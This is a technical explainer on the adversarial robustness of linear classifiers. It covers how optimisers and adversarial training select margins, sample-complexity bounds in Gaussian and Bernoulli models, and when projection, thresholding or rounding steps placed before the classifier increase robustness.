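Tramèr and Boneh found similar conflicts in neural networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained against several kinds of perturbation usually had 5 to 10% more error than networks trained against one kind. Training against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together on MNIST gave only about 50% robust accuracy. This was partly because the attacks used in training could no longer get useful gradients from the networks, so the unavoidable conflict explains only part of the low accuracy.

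### How training selects the norm

Many classifiers are trained without explicitly maximising a margin. On separable data, the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−yⱼ(w·x⁽ʲ⁾ + b))), summed over the examples, has no minimum, because scaling up w and b in a correct classifier always lowers it. The weights keep growing during training, but their direction can converge to a limit that depends on the optimiser. Researchers call this effect of the optimiser its implicit bias.

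Faghri and colleagues combined the three-way equivalence with a 2018 theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues about steepest descent. Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss most for its length, and "length" can refer to any norm. The theorem covers separable data and the exponential loss, with sufficiently small steps. It shows that the smallest score divided by the norm of w approaches its largest possible value in the norm that measures the steps. Three familiar methods follow:

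- Gradient descent measures steps by their L2 norm and leads to the largest L2 margin.
- Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, measures steps by their L1 norm. It leads to the largest L-infinity margin.
- Sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, measures steps by their L-infinity norm and leads to the largest L1 margin.

This is easy to check in the example with one strong coordinate, where the gradient always points along v when b = 0. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent therefore produces weights proportional to v, coordinate descent changes only the first weight, and sign descent keeps all weights equal. These are the three classifiers in the table.

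The theorem leaves out the bias b. Faghri and colleagues suggest treating b as the weight of an extra coordinate that always equals 1, but b then counts toward the norm, so the result can differ slightly from the true maximum-margin classifier. Convergence can also be slow. In experiments with 100 random input coordinates, coordinate descent was still slightly short of the best L-infinity margin after 10,000 steps. The differences between the optimisers grew with the ratio of coordinates to training examples, because a larger ratio leaves more separating hyperplanes to choose from.

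The margin that training maximises depends on the model's architecture as well as the optimiser. A two-layer linear convolutional network computes a linear function of its input, but under some conditions on convergence, gradient descent on its layers minimises the L1 norm of the Fourier coefficients of the overall weights rather than maximising the L2 margin. Faghri and colleagues conclude that such a network is maximally robust to perturbations whose size is limited at each frequency instead of each pixel.

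#### Adam

Adam, the usual optimiser for deep learning, divides each coordinate of the averaged gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size. When the gradient changes slowly, the result is close to the gradient's sign, so Adam behaves much like sign descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam with suitably decreasing steps reaches the maximum "ℓ∞-margin" of a linear classifier, where ℓ∞ is the norm of the weights. The dual of L-infinity is L1, so this classifier has the largest margin in L1 distance and is not generally the most robust one against L-infinity perturbations.

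In practice, Adam adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which PyTorch sets to 10⁻⁸ by default. Earlier work showed that with this constant Adam eventually maximises the L2 margin. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026), the two results are compatible. While the gradients are much larger than the constant, the steps resemble sign descent and lead close to the largest L1 margin. Once the gradients are much smaller than the constant, the steps become proportional to the gradient, but by then the weights are so large that their direction changes very slowly.

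Fan and Szepesvári calculated how long this takes when the step size falls as a power of the number of steps, t. If it falls more slowly than 1/t, the switch to gradient-like steps takes a number of steps polynomial in log(1/κ), where κ is the constant, and getting noticeably closer to the largest L2 margin takes a number polynomial in 1/κ. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, the two times become polynomial and exponential in 1/κ, respectively. These results apply to very small κ and don't predict where a particular training run stops, but they suggest that many runs end long before reaching the L2 solution.

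The analysis assumes that each step uses the whole training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that when Adam uses one example at a time, it converges to the L2 solution on some data sets. The same paper proves that Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, reaches the largest L1 margin for any batch size. *Watch Your Step* (2026) argues that Adam's bias also depends on the learning-rate schedule.

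None of these papers finds that Adam generally favours the L-infinity margin. In the example with one strong coordinate, Adam's early solution has an L-infinity margin of about 0.11 and its eventual solution about 0.18, while the largest possible margin is 1.

#### A small explicit penalty

Adding λ‖w‖₁ to the training loss selects the norm more directly. Faghri and colleagues conclude from earlier work by Rosset, Zhu and Hastie that, as λ approaches zero, the direction of the solution approaches that of a classifier with the largest L-infinity margin. A small λ permits large weights, and the examples with the lowest scores then account for almost all of the loss. For a given L1 norm, the loss is therefore lowest when the smallest score is as large as possible.

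This is compatible with Tanay and Griffin's finding that weaker regularisation made linear classifiers more vulnerable, because the two results concern different quantities. The margin is the smallest radius in the training set, so a few mislabelled or noisy examples can determine the whole boundary, as the noise images did for Tanay and Griffin's hard-margin classifier. Stronger regularisation lets the classifier fit those examples less closely and gain larger radii on the rest. The maximum-margin classifier is therefore the best choice only if the goal is to maximise the smallest radius.

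### Adversarial training of a linear classifier

Adversarial training replaces each training example with the most harmful point in its epsilon-ball. For a linear classifier, this lowers every score by ε‖w‖₁, so the logistic loss becomes

Σⱼ ln(1 + exp(−yⱼ(w·x⁽ʲ⁾ + b) + ε‖w‖₁)).

This resembles the loss with an added L1 penalty,

Σⱼ ln(1 + exp(−yⱼ(w·x⁽ʲ⁾ + b))) + λ‖w‖₁,

but the norm is inside the logarithm in the first formula and outside it in the second. The added penalty pulls the weights toward zero with constant strength λ. In adversarial training, the strength of the pull is ε times the sum over the examples of

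1 / (1 + exp(yⱼ(w·x⁽ʲ⁾ + b) − ε‖w‖₁)).

Each term is close to 1 for an example that the attack pushes far onto the wrong side and close to 0 for one that stays well on the right side. When the classifier separates all the cubes, the pull fades as the weights grow, and the loss can approach zero. Adversarial training then has no finite solution, like ordinary training on separable data, and the optimiser again influences the direction of the weights.

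#### What gradient descent finds

With b = 0, gradient descent on the adversarial loss approaches the direction w that maximises

(smallest value of yⱼ w·x⁽ʲ⁾ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂.

This is the L2 margin of the cubes instead of the points. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) established the result for very small steps. It also gives an example in which the L2 solution is proportional to (10, 1), the L-infinity solution is (1, 0), and adversarial training leads to weights between them, proportional to (19, 1). *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) extended the result to any constant step size. Its bound on the distance from the limiting direction after t steps falls only as ln ln t / ln t, and it gives a data set on which convergence is no faster.

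For the data ±v, one can calculate the limit directly. The numerator is largest when each weight has the same sign as the corresponding coordinate of v, and it then equals the sum of |wᵢ|(|vᵢ| − ε). A coordinate with |vᵢ| ≤ ε cannot increase this sum, so its weight should be zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the magnitudes of the remaining weights should be proportional to |vᵢ| − ε. The resulting weight vector is proportional to v after soft-thresholding, which moves each coordinate toward zero by ε and stops at zero.

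In the example with one strong coordinate, ordinary gradient descent gives an L-infinity margin of 0.18. Adversarial training with ε = 0.05 changes the weights to 0.95 for the strong coordinate and 0.05 for each weak one, which raises the margin to 0.24. With ε = 0.09, the margin is 0.53. At ε = 0.1, the weights on the weak coordinates become zero and the margin jumps to its maximum of 1, ten times the size of the perturbations used in training.

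Such a jump depends on the data. In general, training at a given ε ensures only that the final classifier tolerates perturbations of size ε, if that is possible, and it may tolerate little more. If ε is close enough to the largest L-infinity margin, adversarial training must lead to the classifier with that margin, because every other direction misclassifies part of the cube around some training point. Faghri and colleagues consider having to know or search for this value a disadvantage compared with using a small L1 penalty. If ε is much too large, the best classifier always predicts the more common class.

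Optimisation can also be difficult, even though the adversarial loss is convex. Feng and Paudice proved that for any ε and any number of steps, there is a data set on which the loss after that many steps still exceeds a positive constant that depends only on ε. On such data, the loss also keeps rising from time to time, however long training continues. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, by contrast, gradient descent with a constant step size eventually lowers the loss at every step.

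#### Why L2 perturbations are different

Salehi and Hassibi (2020) proved in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* that adversarial training with L2 perturbations of the same size ε at every example does not change the direction that gradient descent finds, provided that some classifier still classifies every example correctly under those perturbations. The attack lowers every score by ε‖w‖₂. Dividing by ‖w‖₂ gives the margin, so every classifier's margin shrinks by ε and their order stays the same. If some examples face larger perturbations than others, the boundary moves away from those examples and its direction can change. L-infinity perturbations change the direction even with equal ε, because they shrink the margin by ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which varies from one classifier to another.

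### The best linear rule for Gaussian classes

A large margin on the training set does not guarantee low robust error on new inputs. One can study robust error separately from the difficulty of learning by assuming a known distribution. Suppose the two classes are equally common and have means μ and −μ, and that within each class the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 1.

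With b = 0, the score of a +1 input is normal with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. The most harmful perturbation lowers the mean by ε‖w‖₁, so the robust error is

Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Minimising it is the same problem as for the data ±v, so the best weights are the soft-thresholded mean. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived the best linear rules against L-infinity perturbations for two Gaussian classes, including classes of unequal size. Coordinates whose means are no larger than ε in absolute value get no weight at all. If this is true of every coordinate, no linear rule does better than guessing.

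If μ has one coordinate of 1 and 100 coordinates of 0.1, the best rule when there is no attacker uses weights proportional to μ and has an ordinary error of 7.9%. At ε = 0.1, its robust error is 26%. The soft-thresholded rule uses only the strong coordinate, which lowers the robust error to 18% but doubles the ordinary error to 16%, because the weak coordinates also contain information about the class.

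This trade-off does not exist for L2 perturbations when the classes are equally common. The term ε‖w‖₂ cancels against the denominator, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest robust error. Dobriban and colleagues proved this for all classifiers, not just linear ones. But when one class is more common, the optimal boundary moves further toward the rarer class as ε grows, so no classifier minimises both errors.

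### How many training examples are needed

In practice, the means are unknown, so a learning algorithm has to estimate the weights from data. Small estimation errors reduce L-infinity robustness much more than they reduce accuracy. Suppose only the first of 10,001 coordinates carries information, and the algorithm gives it a weight of 1 but gives each of the others a mistaken weight of ±0.01. An input with a first coordinate of 1 and zeros elsewhere has a score of 1. The mistaken weights raise the L2 norm from 1 to 1.41 and the L1 norm from 1 to 101, so the L2 radius falls from 1 to 0.71 and the L-infinity radius falls from 1 to about 0.01.

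This effect appears in general bounds on how much worse a classifier can do on new inputs than on its training set. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can fit random labels. An attack changes each example's score by ε‖w‖₁. In the complexity, this term is multiplied by the average of N random signs, one per training example, which is typically of order 1/√N. If only ‖w‖₂ ≤ W is required and inputs have n coordinates, ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√n, and the attack adds a term of order εW√(n/N) to the complexity. If ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, the added term is of order εW/√N, which does not depend on n.

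Yin and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds in which limiting any Lp norm of w with p > 1 leaves some dependence on dimension, and only limiting the L1 norm removes it. In their experiments, the gap between robust error on the training set and on new inputs grew with the number of coordinates, and L1 regularisation could reduce it. The bounds cover all classifiers within the norm limit at once, so a particular learning algorithm may do better.

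The VC dimension, another measure of complexity, is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Cullina and colleagues proved in 2018 that it is n + 1 for linear classifiers, with or without an attacker. For the hardest distributions, robust learning therefore needs about as many examples as ordinary learning. On easier data, ordinary learning needs far fewer examples than robust learning. In one model of two Gaussian classes, Schmidt and colleagues found that a constant number of examples is enough for low ordinary error, while low robust error requires a number of order √n.

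This difference can also arise when the classes do not overlap. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) considers distributions for which some linear classifier has zero robust error at radius ε and the L2 diameter of the data is at most a constant multiple of the L2 margin. Under these conditions, the ordinary error of the hard-margin support vector machine falls in proportion to 1/N, whatever the dimension. But for every learning algorithm and every N, some such distribution leads to an expected robust error of at least a constant times n/N. To reach a given robust error in the worst case, the number of training examples must therefore grow in proportion to the number of coordinates. This is because the cubes may leave almost no room for the boundary, and its required position can be determined only from examples close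 to it.

The explicit dependence on dimension disappears if some linear classifier tolerates perturbations of size ε + γ instead of just ε. For this case, Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected robust error at radius ε is of order Δ²/(γ²N), where Δ is the diameter of the input space and N is the number of examples. The diameter can still grow with the number of coordinates. The result holds for both L-infinity and L2 perturbations, and the number of examples needed depends on the spare margin γ, not on ε.

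## When a step before the classifier can help

Let P be a projection step and f the classifier applied after it, so that an input x gets the label f(P(x)). An attacker can still move x anywhere in its epsilon-ball, but f receives only the projection of the perturbed input. The combined classifier is therefore robust at x if and only if P maps the whole epsilon-ball into the region where f assigns the correct label for x.

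The preimage of a region is the set of all inputs that P sends into it. The combined rule is robust at x exactly when the epsilon-ball around x lies inside the preimage of the correct region, and its robust radius is the distance from x to the preimage of the wrong region.

The distance from P(x) to the boundary of f can be a misleading guide to the radius at x. Suppose inputs are single numbers, f labels them by sign, and x = 0.1. Multiplying every input by 1000 moves x to 100, far from the boundary at 0, but the radius is still 0.1 because the same inputs still get the label −1. A step that sends every number above −5 to 0.001 and all others to −0.001 leaves x very close to the boundary of f, yet gives it a radius of 5.1. It also changes the label of inputs such as −3 from −1 to +1. The preimages of the two classes together fill the input space, so a step can enlarge one only by shrinking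 the other. This helps if the other class has no data in or near the part it loses.

### Steps that leave the classifier linear

Applying a strictly increasing function g to the score changes no decisions if the threshold moves from 0 to g(0), because g(s) > g(0) exactly when s > 0. For example, logistic regression converts scores to probabilities with g(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) and uses the threshold 1/2. Any other threshold has the same effect as a different bias b. Applying g can still make a gradient-based attack fail without changing the robust radius, because the gradient is nearly zero where g is almost flat and may round to zero.

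A linear step multiplies the input by a matrix A. The score is then

w·(Ax) + b = (Aᵀw)·x + b,

so the combined rule is a linear classifier with the weights Aᵀw. Its robust radius in the L-infinity norm is |w·(Ax) + b| / ‖Aᵀw‖₁. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves the corresponding result for every convex loss and every norm: the worst perturbation of size ε shifts the prediction by ε times the dual norm of the combined weights.

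A linear step therefore cannot raise the margin above that of the best linear classifier on the original inputs. It can only change which linear classifier training finds. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) explains why principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most, can make a support vector machine more robust. To use the information in a direction with small variance λ, the classifier needs a coefficient proportional to 1/√λ, and an attacker exploits large coefficients. Dropping the direction forces its coefficient to zero. In the earlier tilted-boundary example, with classes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and weights (1, 9), dropping the second coordinate raises the L-infinity radius from 0.1 to 1, although better training could have found the weights (1, 0) without this step.

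### Orthogonal projections can lengthen a perturbation

An orthogonal projection maps each input to the closest point in a subspace, measured by L2 distance. It removes only the part of a vector that is perpendicular to the subspace, so it never increases the L2 norm, but it can increase the L-infinity norm.

Subtracting the mean is an example. The step computes the average of the n coordinates and subtracts it from each of them, which is the orthogonal projection onto the hyperplane of inputs whose coordinates add up to zero. The perturbation (1, −1, …, −1) has the average −(n − 2)/n, so its first coordinate becomes

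1 + (n − 2)/n = 2(1 − 1/n),

and the others shrink to −2/n. For 784 pixels, the largest coordinate grows from 1 to 1.997, while the L2 length falls from 28 to about 2.

No other linear projection onto this hyperplane avoids the problem. Each has the form P(x) = x − (x₁ + … + xₙ)r for some vector r whose entries add up to 1. If a perturbation has 1 in coordinate i and −1 everywhere else, P turns the 1 into 1 + (n − 2)rᵢ. These values average 2 − 2/n over the n choices of i, so at least one perturbation grows by this factor or more. *Hyperplanes of finite-dimensional normed spaces with the maximal relative projection constant* (Kobos, 2014) cites a theorem by Bohnenblust that in any norm, every hyperplane through the origin has a linear projection that makes perturbations grow by a factor of at most 2 − 2/n. The hyperplane of zero-sum inputs is therefore a worst case.

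The longer perturbations can reduce robustness even when the step leaves the data unchanged. Suppose one class is the point v = (1, −1/(n−1), …, −1/(n−1)) and the other is −v. Each point's coordinates already add up to zero. Without the step, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate has an L-infinity margin of 1. With the step, its combined weights are 1 − 1/n for the first coordinate and −1/n for the others. Their L1 norm is 2(1 − 1/n), so the margin falls to about 0.5. Retraining cannot raise the margin any further. The combined weights always add up to zero, so the positive and negative weights each make up half of the L1 norm. This limits the margin to half the difference between the largest and smallest coordinates of v, which is about 0.5.

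Projecting onto fewer dimensions can do more damage. In the earlier example with one coordinate of 1 and 100 coordinates of 0.1, the classes lie on a line through the origin. After orthogonal projection onto that line, the combined weights of every classifier are proportional to v. The classifier that used only the strong coordinate becomes the support vector machine's solution, and its L-infinity margin drops from 1 to 0.18.

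*On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that, under certain assumptions, orthogonal projection onto the subspace that contains the data does not reduce L-infinity robustness. The result cannot hold without such assumptions, because in both examples projecting onto a subspace that contains the data reduces robustness.

### Moving to the nearest point of a set

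A nearest-point projection replaces the input with the closest member of some set C. The set could be a grid, a curved surface or a list of examples, and need not be a subspace. If x belongs to C and the attacker moves it to x′, at most ε away, then the projected point P(x′) lies within 2ε of x in the same norm.

The proof takes two steps. Since x is itself a member of C at distance at most ε from x′, the closest member is no further away, so ‖P(x′) − x′‖ ≤ ε. By the triangle inequality,

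‖P(x′) − x‖ ≤ ‖P(x′) − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 2ε.

This holds for every norm and every set that has a nearest member for each input, however the step breaks ties.

If the members of C are more than 2ε apart, x is the only member within 2ε of x, so P(x′) = x. The step then undoes every perturbation of size ε, and f receives x, as it would without an attack. For inputs in C, robust error therefore equals ordinary error for any f, even if the attacker has full knowledge of the step.

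If C is continuous, x has other members of C arbitrarily close to it, and the attacker can use the step to reach some of them. By the lemma, the step can at most double a perturbation, so a classifier with robust radius r is guaranteed a radius of only r/2 behind the step. Subtracting the mean shows that the radius can fall almost this far when n is large, because it can enlarge perturbations by a factor of up to 2(1 − 1/n). The lemma applies because subtracting the mean projects each input to the nearest point on the zero-sum hyperplane. This point is the same in the L2 and L-infinity norms, since the hyperplane's weights are all equal.

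Mapping inputs onto a continuous set C can still help, because f then receives only members of C. Let r_C be the distance from x to the nearest member of C that f labels differently. By the lemma, the robust radius of the combined rule is at least r_C/2. With the tilted weights (1, 9), the point (1, 0) is 0.1 from the boundary. The data lie on the horizontal axis, where the nearest point with the other label is 1 away. An L-infinity nearest-point projection onto the axis therefore raises the guaranteed radius from 0.1 to 0.5.

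Suppose f labels all of C correctly, and let D be the smallest distance between members of different classes, which *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (2019) calls the class-wise distance. The combined rule then labels every member of C correctly under any perturbation smaller than D/2. No classifier can guarantee more for all of C, because the midpoint between two members of different classes at distance D is D/2 from both and can have only one label.

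The lemma's 2ε bound assumes that the input lies exactly in C. New inputs rarely do, and for an input at distance η from C the bound grows to 2ε + η. The step must also measure distance in the same norm as the attacker's budget. If it finds the nearest point in L2 while the attacker has an L-infinity budget, x′ can be ε√n from x in L2, and the bound becomes 2ε√n, which is 56ε for 784 pixels.

### The majority of three bits

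A small example shows how much a non-linear step can add. The inputs are the eight corners of the cube {−1, +1}³, and the label is the majority sign of the three coordinates.

A linear classifier with weights (1, 1, 1) and b = 0 classifies all eight corners correctly. Its scores are ±3 for the two corners with three equal signs and ±1 for the other six. The smallest absolute score is 1 and the L1 norm of the weights is 3, so the L-infinity margin is 1/3. An attacker can lower every coordinate of (1, 1, −1) by 1/3 and reach (2/3, 2/3, −4/3), where the score is zero.

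No other linear classifier does better. The average of the corners (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which lies in the convex hull of the positive class. By symmetry, (−1/3, −1/3, −1/3) lies in the convex hull of the negative class. These two points are 2/3 apart in L-infinity distance, so the margin of any linear classifier is at most half that, or 1/3.

Now suppose the step moves each input to the nearest corner before the same classifier labels it. Different corners are 2 apart in L-infinity distance, so by the lemma the step recovers the original corner for every ε below 1. This triples the margin, and no classifier can achieve a larger one, because (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1) have different labels and are only 2 apart. In terms of preimages, the step replaces one tilted plane with a boundary made of pieces of the three coordinate planes, which is at distance 1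 from every corner.

For an odd number n of bits, the same argument gives a best linear margin of 1/n, while a classifier that first moves the input to the nearest corner still tolerates every ε below 1. The added step therefore enlarges the margin by a factor of n.

The step works here because the majority is already a linear function of the corners. Each corner's label is easy to compute, and the only difficulty is that the attacker can combine many small changes.

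### Nakkiran's separations

Majority voting on corners also shows that some tasks have an accurate linear classifier and a robust non-linear one, but no robust linear one. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, uses a random version to argue that robust classification may require more complex classifiers. In his example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of n coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. This is a case of the two-valued model that Schmidt and colleagues used to study rounding.

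With 40,000 coordinates, their sum has mean 800y and a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign is wrong only 0.003% of the time. Random noise of up to 0.5 per coordinate raises the error to 0.006%, but an attacker with ε = 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000. Rounding each coordinate to −1 or +1 before summing brings the robust error back to 0.003% for every ε below 1.

Nakkiran proves that other weights do not solve the problem. To withstand ε = 0.5, the score in favour of the true label must exceed 0.5‖w‖₁, but its mean is at most 0.02‖w‖₁. By a standard inequality for sums of bounded random terms, this happens with probability at most

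exp(−0.48²‖w‖₁² / (2‖w‖₂²)),

which never exceeds 0.89. Every linear classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 11%, however many coordinates there are. (The paper states its result for ε above 0.01, but the coordinates have mean 0.02y, so ε has to exceed 0.02.)

Spreading the weight over more coordinates makes the classifier less robust. With k equal weights and the rest zero, robust accuracy is at most exp(−0.115k). For k = 41 this is below 1%, although the ordinary error is still about 45%. More generally, Nakkiran proves that for classifiers with weights of 0 or 1, the robust error plus a fixed power of the ordinary error is at least 1. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness exists here only among the simple classifiers, since the rounded sum is both accurate and robust. Earlier work had explained the trade-off as a property of the task.

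Nakkiran concedes that rounding is a very small addition to a linear classifier, and that it works because the data take only two values. His other example requires a much larger addition. Let z be a string of n random bits and g a function that assigns each string a 0 or a 1. The input consists of the bits and one extra coordinate, ε·g(z), and the label is g(z). A classifier that uses only the extra coordinate is always right when there is no attack. But an attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a change of at most ε, so a robust classifier must compute g from the bits.

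For some functions g, any program that predicts g noticeably better than guessing has a running time that grows exponentially with n. A randomly chosen g has this property with high probability. For such a function, every faster classifier has a robust error close to 50%. When ε is below 1/2, a classifier that rounds the bits and then computes g has no robust error, but it takes exponential time.

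The lemma also applies to this task. Two inputs with different bits are at least 1 apart, so moving to the nearest possible input recovers the additional coordinate for every ε below 1/2, and the simple classifier becomes robust. But this step has to compute g(z), which is the hard part of the task, so adding it does not make the task easier. Nakkiran admits that such functions are unlikely to occur in nature and suggests reading g as a function that is hard for networks of the size in use.

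### The parity construction

In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) give an example in which the robust rule is easy to compute but needs both a linear and a non-linear feature. They use it to support their explanation of why networks trained on fast gradient sign attacks can suddenly lose robustness.

Each input has one real coordinate, x₀, followed by p random bits. The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden selection of k bits determines the parity, which is 1 if the number of ones among them is odd and 0 otherwise. The parity is independent of the label, so on its own it is useless. The coordinate x₀ lies above a threshold ρ if the label is 1 and below it if the label is 0. Its distance from ρ depends on the parity:

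- If the parity equals the label, x₀ is at most ε from ρ.
- If the parity differs from the label, x₀ is between 2ε and 3ε from ρ.

A linear classifier that compares x₀ with ρ makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but half of the inputs are within ε of its boundary. The robust rule uses this comparison only when x₀ is more than ε from ρ. Otherwise, it rounds the bits and returns their parity. For ε below 1/2, this rule tolerates every perturbation smaller than ε. An attacker cannot push an input that starts close to ρ more than ε onto the wrong side, and within ε of ρ the parity gives the right answer. An input that starts at least 2ε from ρ stays more than ε away, so the comparison still classifies it correctly.

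No linear classifier can do this if k is at least 2. The attacker can move x₀ to exactly ρ whenever it starts close to ρ, so the classifier must separate odd parity from even parity using the bits alone. No hyperplane separates them, because the strings of either parity average 1/2 in every bit, so their convex hulls overlap. Rounding the bits does not help a linear classifier, since it only restores strings that the classifier already could not separate. For the same reason, robust classification requires a polynomial of degree at least k.

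Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also show that an algorithm can learn the rule efficiently. It estimates ρ from x₀, keeps the examples that are close to the estimate, and finds the hidden bits by solving linear equations. Because the estimate is not exact, their proof covers only perturbations of up to ε/2 for inputs that start outside the band.

### The Gaussian model, where no step helps

In all these tasks, linear rules fail because of their shape. A classifier can also fail because the training examples contain too little information, and then no step before the classifier can help. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for two equally common Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ. Every coordinate has standard deviation σ within each class. The L2 norm of θ is about √n, so a typical coordinate of θ is about 1 in absolute value.

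If σ is at most a small constant times n^(1/4), one labelled example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. For robustness, the weights of the linear classifier are the average of N examples, each multiplied by its label. If σ ≤ n^(1/4)/32 and ε is between n^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, about 64ε²√n examples bring the robust error down to 1% with high probability.

Their lower bound applies to every learning algorithm and every kind of classifier. If the coordinates of θ are themselves random, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and

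N ≤ ε²σ² / (8 ln n),

then the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/n)/2. A classifier that always gives the same answer does about as well. For σ of order n^(1/4), the limit is of order ε²√n/ln n, which matches the upper bound except for the logarithm.

The proof uses the best estimate of θ from N examples, a vector m whose coordinates are normally distributed with standard deviation √(N/(σ² + N)). When N is much smaller than σ², this is about √N/σ. The largest of n standard normal values is very unlikely to exceed 2√(2 ln n), so when N is below the stated limit, every coordinate of m is very likely smaller than ε in absolute value. Given only the examples, a new input from the positive class is normally distributed around m, and one from the negative class around −m, with the same spread. The attacker can therefore subtract m from positive inputs and add it to negative ones, which gives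 both classes the same distribution around zero. As in Tramèr and Boneh's trade-off, no rule then does better than guessing.

This argument still applies with a projection step, because P followed by f is itself a classifier. The two classes have the same distribution before P is applied, so no map, including rounding, can distinguish them. The attack uses one fixed vector that does not depend on the classifier, so the argument also applies if the attacker shifts the class means by up to ε after training instead of changing individual inputs.

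With 10,000 coordinates, σ = 5 and ε = 0.9, a linear classifier trained on one example has an ordinary error of about 0.004%, but by the theorem, any classifier trained on one example has an expected robust error of at least 48%. A robust linear classifier does exist, because soft-thresholding θ, if it were known, would give one with a robust error of practically zero. Finding a robust classifier takes more data. With 25 examples, soft-thresholding the estimate m gives a rule that is still linear and has a robust error of about 0.004%. In the range of the upper bound, a more complex rule could reduce the number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

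The lower bound is an average over all possible values of θ. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an algorithm could therefore do well on the values that occur in real data and badly on most others. A step that contains information about θ from another source, such as a larger data set, could lower the number of examples needed. The noise in real images may also be weaker than in the model, which would lower that number.

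## Thresholding and rounding the input

Thresholding replaces each coordinate with one of two values, depending on which side of a cut-off it lies. Rounding moves each coordinate to the nearest of several evenly spaced levels. Both treat every coordinate separately, so they take little computation and are easy to analyse. Whether they make a linear classifier more robust depends on how close the data lie to the cut-offs.

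### The Bernoulli model

Thresholding works best on data that already take only two values. Schmidt and colleagues studied this case in their Bernoulli model, where every input is a corner of the cube {−1, +1}ⁿ. An unknown corner θ represents the positive class and the opposite corner, −θ, the negative class. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each coordinate xᵢ independently equals yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise. Nakkiran's voting example is the case τ = 0.01 with a known θ.

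One labelled example is enough for a low ordinary error if τ is at least a constant times n^(−1/4). The classifier uses the example, multiplied by its label, as its weight vector. Each coordinate of a new input adds 4τ² on average to the score in favour of the true label. Over n coordinates, the total has mean 4τ²n and a standard deviation of about √n. With τ = 0.1 and 10,000 coordinates, the mean is 400 and the standard deviation is about 100, so the error is about 0.003%.

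This classifier is not robust, because its weights are all 1 or −1. A perturbation of size ε can therefore lower every score by 10,000ε, and ε = 0.04 is enough to misclassify half the inputs. Adding up several labelled examples gives better weights, because the random errors partly cancel. With 25 examples, a typical input has a robust radius of about 0.17. With θ itself as the weight vector, the typical radius is 0.2, or 2τ.

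Every algorithm that learns a linear classifier needs more examples for robustness in this model. Schmidt and colleagues assume that θ is a random corner, that τ is proportional to n^(−1/4) and that ε is below 3τ. They prove that the expected robust error is at least 1/2 − γ, for any γ between 0 and 1/2, if the number of examples N is at most a constant times

ε²γ²n / ln(n/γ).

When ε is a fixed multiple of τ, this lower bound on the number of examples grows like √n/ln n, while ordinary learning still takes one example. The proof first shows that N examples give little information about any single bit of θ. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the mean score of a learned classifier is at most of order τ²√N·‖w‖₁, and the attacker can lower it by ε‖w‖₁. The constants in the proof are too weak to give a useful bound at τ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, so the theorem mainly describes how the required number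 of examples grows.

Once ε exceeds 3τ, more examples no longer help, because every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6. The proof considers the best case, in which all weights have the right sign. Each coordinate then supports the true label with probability 1/2 + τ. This is equivalent to fixing the coordinate to support the true label with probability 2τ and deciding it by a fair coin toss otherwise. The fixed coordinates contribute 2τ‖w‖₁ to the score on average, so by Markov's inequality they contribute less than 3τ‖w‖₁ with probability at least 1/3. The coin tosses contribute zero or less with probability at least 1/2. The score is therefore below 3τ‖w‖₁ with probability at least 1/6, and an attacker with ε > 3τ can then make it negative.

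For τ = 0.1, this means the robust error cannot be small when ε is above 0.3. Among classifiers with equal weights on some coordinates and zero on the rest, the best one for ε just above 0.3 uses three coordinates and has a robust error of 35%, well above 1/6.

Thresholding at zero replaces xᵢ with +1 if xᵢ ≥ 0 and with −1 otherwise. As in Nakkiran's example, this undoes every perturbation with ε below 1, so the classifier learned from one training example has the same robust error as ordinary error, about 0.003% in the example. No classifier can be robust at ε = 1, because an attacker can then move every input to the zero vector. Thresholding extends the range of perturbations the classifier can withstand from at most 0.3 to anything below 1 without additional training examples, whereas no such step removes the need for them in the Gaussian model.

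### Rounding values that are evenly spread

When a linear classifier's input is first thresholded or rounded, one can calculate the worst case exactly. The score is a weighted sum of the thresholded or rounded coordinates, so the attacker can choose the best change to each coordinate separately.

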